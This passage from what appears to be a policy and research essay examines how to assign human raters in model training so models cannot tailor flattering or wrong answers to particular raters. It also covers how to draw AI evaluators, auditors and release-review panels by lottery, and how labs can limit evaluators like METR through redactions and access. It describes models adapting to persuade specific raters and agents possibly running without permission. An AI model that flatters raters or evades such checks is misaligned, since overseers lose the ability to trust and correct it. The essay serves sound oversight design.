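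An obvious remedy is to have one person hold the conversation and a different, randomly drawn person rate it. The model may still learn a lot about the user, but it gains nothing from flattering them unless the rater also approves. The rater shouldn't see how the user reacted, though. Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' reactions with scores from a separate AI that wasn't told what the users wanted. Among at-fault writers who asked for honesty, raising the share of approval-seekers from zero to 50% still increased the model's endorsement by 13 points, compared with 17 under the original scoring. The separate AI had read the users' replies, so it probably inferred their wishes from them.

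A second rater who is a stranger to the user also knows less about what the user needed. Someone who asks for help with a broken printer knows whether the advice worked, while the second rater can only judge whether it sounds sensible. The lab could tell the rater facts like whether the advice worked without revealing whether the user was pleased.

A specialist question also reveals something about who will rate the answer, though less obviously. In the earlier example where only six people understood biology, a model given a biology question could tailor its answer to those six, even if the lab chose among them at random.

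### An experiment that could settle it

No published study appears to have trained the same model under different ways of assigning human raters. The invented lab could do it with 20 raters, 20 narrow subjects such as tenancy law, and four groups of identical models:

| Group | Who rates each answer | What the prompt reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | One rater per subject throughout | The subject identifies the rater |
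| Rotated | One rater per subject, changing every week | The subject identifies the rater only for that week |
| Random | Anyone from the 20, drawn for each answer | Nothing about the rater |
| Random, with profiles | Anyone from the 20, drawn for each answer | A short description of the rater |

The same people would rate answers from all four groups without knowing which model wrote each one. The fourth group is meant to separate the effect of mixing raters from the effect of hiding them. The lab would update the reward models every week so that rotation could have an effect.

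Outside experts who had supplied no training ratings would then identify the wrong answers, using all the evidence and with no time limit. For each wrong answer, the lab would check whether the rater assigned to that subject approved it and whether other raters did. If the assigned raters approved 60% of the wrong answers from a model in the fixed group and the other raters approved only 45%, the 15-point gap would measure how far the model had adapted to particular people. Any rise since the start of training in the share of wrong answers the other raters approved would measure errors that the pool shares.

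The lab could also test capture by secretly asking one rater to favour answers that recommend an invented product. That rater would supply every rating on one subject in the fixed group, but only about 5% of them in the random group. The lab could then count how often each model recommends the product to see how much of the rater's influence remained under random assignment.

Random assignment would pass if the gap appeared in the fixed group, shrank in the random group and returned when the prompt included profiles, provided the experts found the random group's answers at least as accurate. If the rotated group did equally well, a lab could use a simple timetable instead. Random assignment would fail if wrong answers convinced all raters about equally in every group, because the raters would be making the same errors, or if accuracy dropped because people were rating subjects they didn't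 understand.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong answers that raters approve, the lab would need about 390 wrong answers per group. The effect of knowing whom to persuade is probably closer to two points, and detecting a fall that small would take about 9,800 per group. The lab should also train several models per group, since chance differences between training runs can be large. Two of Zhang and colleagues' runs had the same mix of users, but one raised endorsement of at-fault writers who asked for honesty by 11 points and the other by 21.

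A trial with AI judges would be cheaper. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, can already draw the judge's instructions at random each time, so that a model can't adapt to one wording. The lab could track how often the judge's verdicts match the truth as training continues, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does with a single unchanging judge. But the trial might find little difference between the groups even if a trial with human raters would find one. AI judges agree with one another more than people do, and *QUBRIC* (2026) found that replacing one AI judge with another hardly changed the trained model's quality when the judges applied the same written criteria.

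## Could testers, auditors and release reviewers of AI labs be drawn at random?

Only a few organisations can test a lab's most advanced models for dangerous abilities, whereas the lab can spread its rating work over thousands of people. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), developers commission such tests from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and Irregular, which tests hacking skills. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early talks with several others. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models.

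The labs mostly decide which evaluators get access. *Frontier AI Auditing* found at the end of 2025 that taking part was voluntary and that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has. Those with deeper access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers had a lot of influence over what these evaluators tested, when they tested it and what they published. In 2026 Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, a company could keep it with an evaluator it chose itself.

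### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR depends on the labs more for access, which a lab can withdraw, than for money. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free computing time on their models. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months of 2026.

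METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how this affected its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models to find out whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't have made such an operation hard to shut down. Each company could withdraw without any public notice until it had approved the use of its private information. The companies could also redact that information, though they had no right to approve the report. METR writes that its need for good working relationships influenced the design and made METR slower to challenge redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor very relevant.

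METR's next large project shows what a lab can withhold even from an evaluator it trusts. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and received no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast.

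Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details might help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Bot Mutiny notes that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

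A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has.

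But METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A fully captured evaluator is unlikely to have written either review. Any influence is more likely to affect which requests METR doesn't make and which redactions it doesn't contest, and outsiders can't count those.

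If a lottery had picked the evaluator and Anthropic had been obliged to accept the result, the company could not have replaced a critic with someone friendlier. It could still have redacted the evidence and dropped the check, whoever was drawn. The plants in Gujarat had to admit their randomly assigned auditors because a court had made audits compulsory. Most of the benefit of drawing AI evaluators at random would likewise depend on a right of access that the lab can't withdraw.

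### Licensed auditors, chosen by the lab

Reformers have concentrated on who may audit a lab and what the audit must cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation scheme for auditors and a nonprofit body that would oversee them and could revoke their accreditation. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A lottery would be compatible with these proposals and could draw from the list of accredited auditors.

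The main legislative proposals rely on licensed private verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, describes several versions:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.
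- California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body.
- Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court.
- Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

According to the essay, developers would typically select and pay the verifier under these frameworks. The state would decide who enters the pool, but the developer would choose from it, so verifiers would have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had before the experiment. An agency that licenses the verifiers could instead assign them at random, as Gujarat does now.

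Other rules cover a lab's duties in more detail than they cover its auditor. New York's RAISE Act gives auditors requirements to check a lab against, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, it only partly covers deliberate misuse of AI systems and unintended behaviour by them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing their risk management and reporting to the board but, as Gomez and colleagues explain, lets each company decide who that is.

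The AI Frontiers essay proposes replacing the hired verifier with compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if they get it wrong. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of insured damage. An insurer that believes the lab's claim of 0.1% might charge $1 million a year for cover that pays out an average of $10 million a year. A lenient insurer would therefore lose money, even if the lab chose it. This works less well for the largest disasters. If the damage could reach $100 billion but the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has little reason to care about the other $99 billion.

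### A lottery with four tickets

Suppose four organisations are qualified to audit a lab and a lottery picks one for each release. Each has a one-in-four chance, which is high enough to make all four worth courting. Without knowing the result of the draw, the lab could invite their staff to its conferences, give all of them free computing time and let them know that it likes to hire from evaluators.

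The draw wouldn't prevent long relationships either. Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that rate a lab would release ten models in three years, and each organisation would have a 94% chance of auditing at least one. An evaluator that wanted to stay on good terms with the lab would know they were likely to work together again.

The pool of four is also effectively smaller if the evaluators specialise. If only one organisation can test hacking skills and only one can test for deception, a lottery among all four will often pick one that can't run the test needed, and restricting the lottery to qualified organisations leaves only one to draw.

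A larger draw becomes possible if the lottery picks people instead of organisations. Suppose each of the four employs ten suitable experts and a panel of three decides by majority. The table shows the lab's chance of a favourable verdict if it has captured whole organisations, along with everyone they employ:

| What the lottery picks | One organisation captured | Two organisations captured |
| --- | --- | --- |
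| One organisation | 25% | 50% |
| Any three of the 40 experts | 15% | 50% |
| Three experts from different organisations | 0% | 50% |

Mixed panels therefore protect well against one captured organisation but no better than a coin toss against two. They also take more work to run, because three strangers would have to improvise the shared tools and methods that an established team already has. The METR assessment took about 28 person-weeks, so three people would have needed around nine weeks, and by then the lab would know who they were.

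### Secrets and job offers

An evaluator who sees an unreleased model learns things a competitor would pay for. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

A lottery fits this system in one respect, because people in the pool don't need to know anything until they are drawn. If everyone who reads a safety file has a 1% chance of leaking it, the risk of at least one leak is about 3% with a panel of three and about 63% if all 100 people on the invented lab's list read the file. But a lottery spreads secrets more widely over time. After ten releases, about 26 people would have read at least one file, compared with three people if the panel were permanent.

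Everyone in the pool would have to pass security checks before the draw, since there would be no time afterwards. Whoever runs the checks has some power over who is in the pool. A lab might use that power to reject strict candidates as security risks, so an outside body should make those decisions and publish how many people it rejects. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

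Job prospects are harder to deal with than secrets. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic had been discussing a role there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A random draw doesn't help if most of the pool would like to work at the lab, because the prospect of a job influences all of them.

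A cooling-off period between working for an evaluator and working for a lab would help, but it would shrink the pool. If the rule excluded two of the six people on the invented lab's list who understand biological risks, each of the other four would have a 75% chance of serving on a panel of three, up from 50%. It might also discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

### A release review for the invented lab

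The invented lab could reduce these problems by having one group gather the evidence and another judge it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company using its equipment. A team like this could test the model for weeks, and the lab would get to know its members. Three people drawn by lot at the end would decide whether the lab had met its own conditions for release. The lab could still try to win over the testers, but it would also have to persuade a panel whose members it couldn't identify in advance.

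An outside body would choose and vet the pool of 100, and members would declare their shares, past employers and any talks about jobs. After testing, the lab and the testers would each put their evidence in the file. The file would then close, and the lab would publish the file's digital fingerprint so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. The draw would take place after that, by a method that outsiders could check later. If the draw came first, the lab could rewrite the file to suit the three people chosen to read it.

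The panel would need more than a day. It could spend three days in a closed office without phones, which is much easier to arrange than keeping 18 jurors in a hotel for a month. Panel members could send written questions to the lab through an independent clerk, and the answers would become part of the file. They would have no direct contact with the lab's staff or the model. They would see the raw test results as well as any summary, because the model might have helped write the summary.

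The question should be narrow enough for three people to answer from the file, so "Is this model safe?" is too broad. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. The lab would therefore have to write its conditions as testable claims before testing began.

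For example, one condition could be that the model's safeguards fail in fewer than 1% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. If they actually failed 1% of the time, there would be only a 5% chance that they would stop 300 independent attempts in a row. The panel could check this condition without deciding how much the world should fear biological weapons. It would check whether the testers had made at least 300 realistic attempts on the version that the lab wanted to release, and whether the safeguards had stopped every one.

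Narrow questions have a serious weakness because the conditions they test can't cover dangers that nobody foresaw. Panel members might notice something alarming in a release that meets every written condition. They could be allowed to send such a concern to the board, which would have to answer it in writing before the release. A general power to refuse would cover more dangers, but verdicts would then depend much more on who was drawn.

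Each member would write down a provisional answer before the discussion, so that a confident colleague couldn't set everyone's opinion. Afterwards the panel would publish its reasons and any dissent, without names and with the secrets removed. The dissent could also have a practical effect. If two members approve the release and one objects, three new people could review the case and decide by majority. The table compares this rule with the two simpler ones:

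| Rule | Dangerous model approved | Safe model refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of three | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Majority of three, with a new panel after a split approval | 0.12% | 3.5% |
| All three must approve | 0.07% | 27% |

For the dangerous model, 10 of the 100 reviewers have taken bribes to approve it, and the honest ones always reject it. For the safe model, nobody has taken a bribe, but each reviewer wrongly rejects it 10% of the time. The second panel protects against bribery nearly as well as a unanimous vote and blocks far fewer safe models. However, it would delay about a quarter of safe models, and it helps against bribery only if at least one honest person on the first panel recognises the danger.

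### What the lab could still control

The panel can judge only the evidence it receives. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. A panel with only the public version would have had a more reassuring picture than the company had.

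Panel members could guard against omissions in the summary by choosing some of the evidence at random. Suppose the testers recorded 2,000 conversations, 5% of which show dangerous behaviour that the summary doesn't mention. Someone who reads 50 conversations drawn by lot has a 92% chance of finding at least one of the dangerous ones. But this works only if the lab hands over all 2,000, and only people who watched the tests can confirm that it has. This is the best reason to let the testers add to the file without the lab's approval.

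A lab can also show the panel a safe system while running a riskier one. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that companies have many versions of their models, including internal ones with fewer restrictions. It also warns that a small change, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can make an approved system more dangerous. The panel's approval should therefore cover one exact configuration and lapse when the lab makes any change that the release rules list as important.

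Managers might avoid the panel by not releasing the model. Brinsa notes that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public still sees the previous generation. The lab could hold the review before most of its employees get access to a model. METR used the date of that access to place unreleased models on a timeline with public ones. Reviews would then be more frequent and happen earlier, when there is less evidence to read.

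Finally, managers could ignore a refusal or quietly rewrite the conditions. Gomez and colleagues propose that labs set up an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of management and could examine release decisions, among other things. Such a team could check every year whether each release went through a fair draw and whether anyone overruled the result. Internal auditors pose less of a security risk than outsiders but are less independent, so they are better suited to checking the procedure than to replacing the panel.

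### What could ordinary citizens decide?

The pool has so far contained only experts, who are few and often have friends in the industry or hope to work there. Drawing juries from the whole population would solve the shortage, and most citizens will never want a job at an AI lab.

The obvious difficulty is that jurors would lack expertise. If researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would resist human control, a jury can't resolve the question in a week of hearing their arguments. Jurors would have to rely on whichever expert explained the matter best, who might work for the lab. Bagg's argument that beginners depend on the people who prepare them applies fully here. A jury could more easily decide whether a lab had broken a clear promise, such as one to publish its test results before a release.

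Secrecy is just as much of a problem. Anthropic would not show the redacted evidence to an elected parliamentary committee, so it is unlikely to show that evidence to residents chosen by lot. A law could force it to, but every new jury would add a dozen or more people who knew the secrets.

Citizens are better placed to decide what a lab should aim for. In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. They mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but gave explanations at least as much weight for hiring and criminal justice. Neither jury had to inspect a system or see company secrets, because the question was what people are owed when a machine makes a decision about them.

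A citizens' panel could do something similar for the invented lab's release conditions. The panel might hear that a 1% limit on safeguard failures would delay a useful medical model by three months, and that a 5% limit would not, then say which it preferred. The experts drawn for each release would check whether the model met the limit. The lab would still influence the citizens, since its staff would probably estimate the delay, but critics could challenge that estimate in public.
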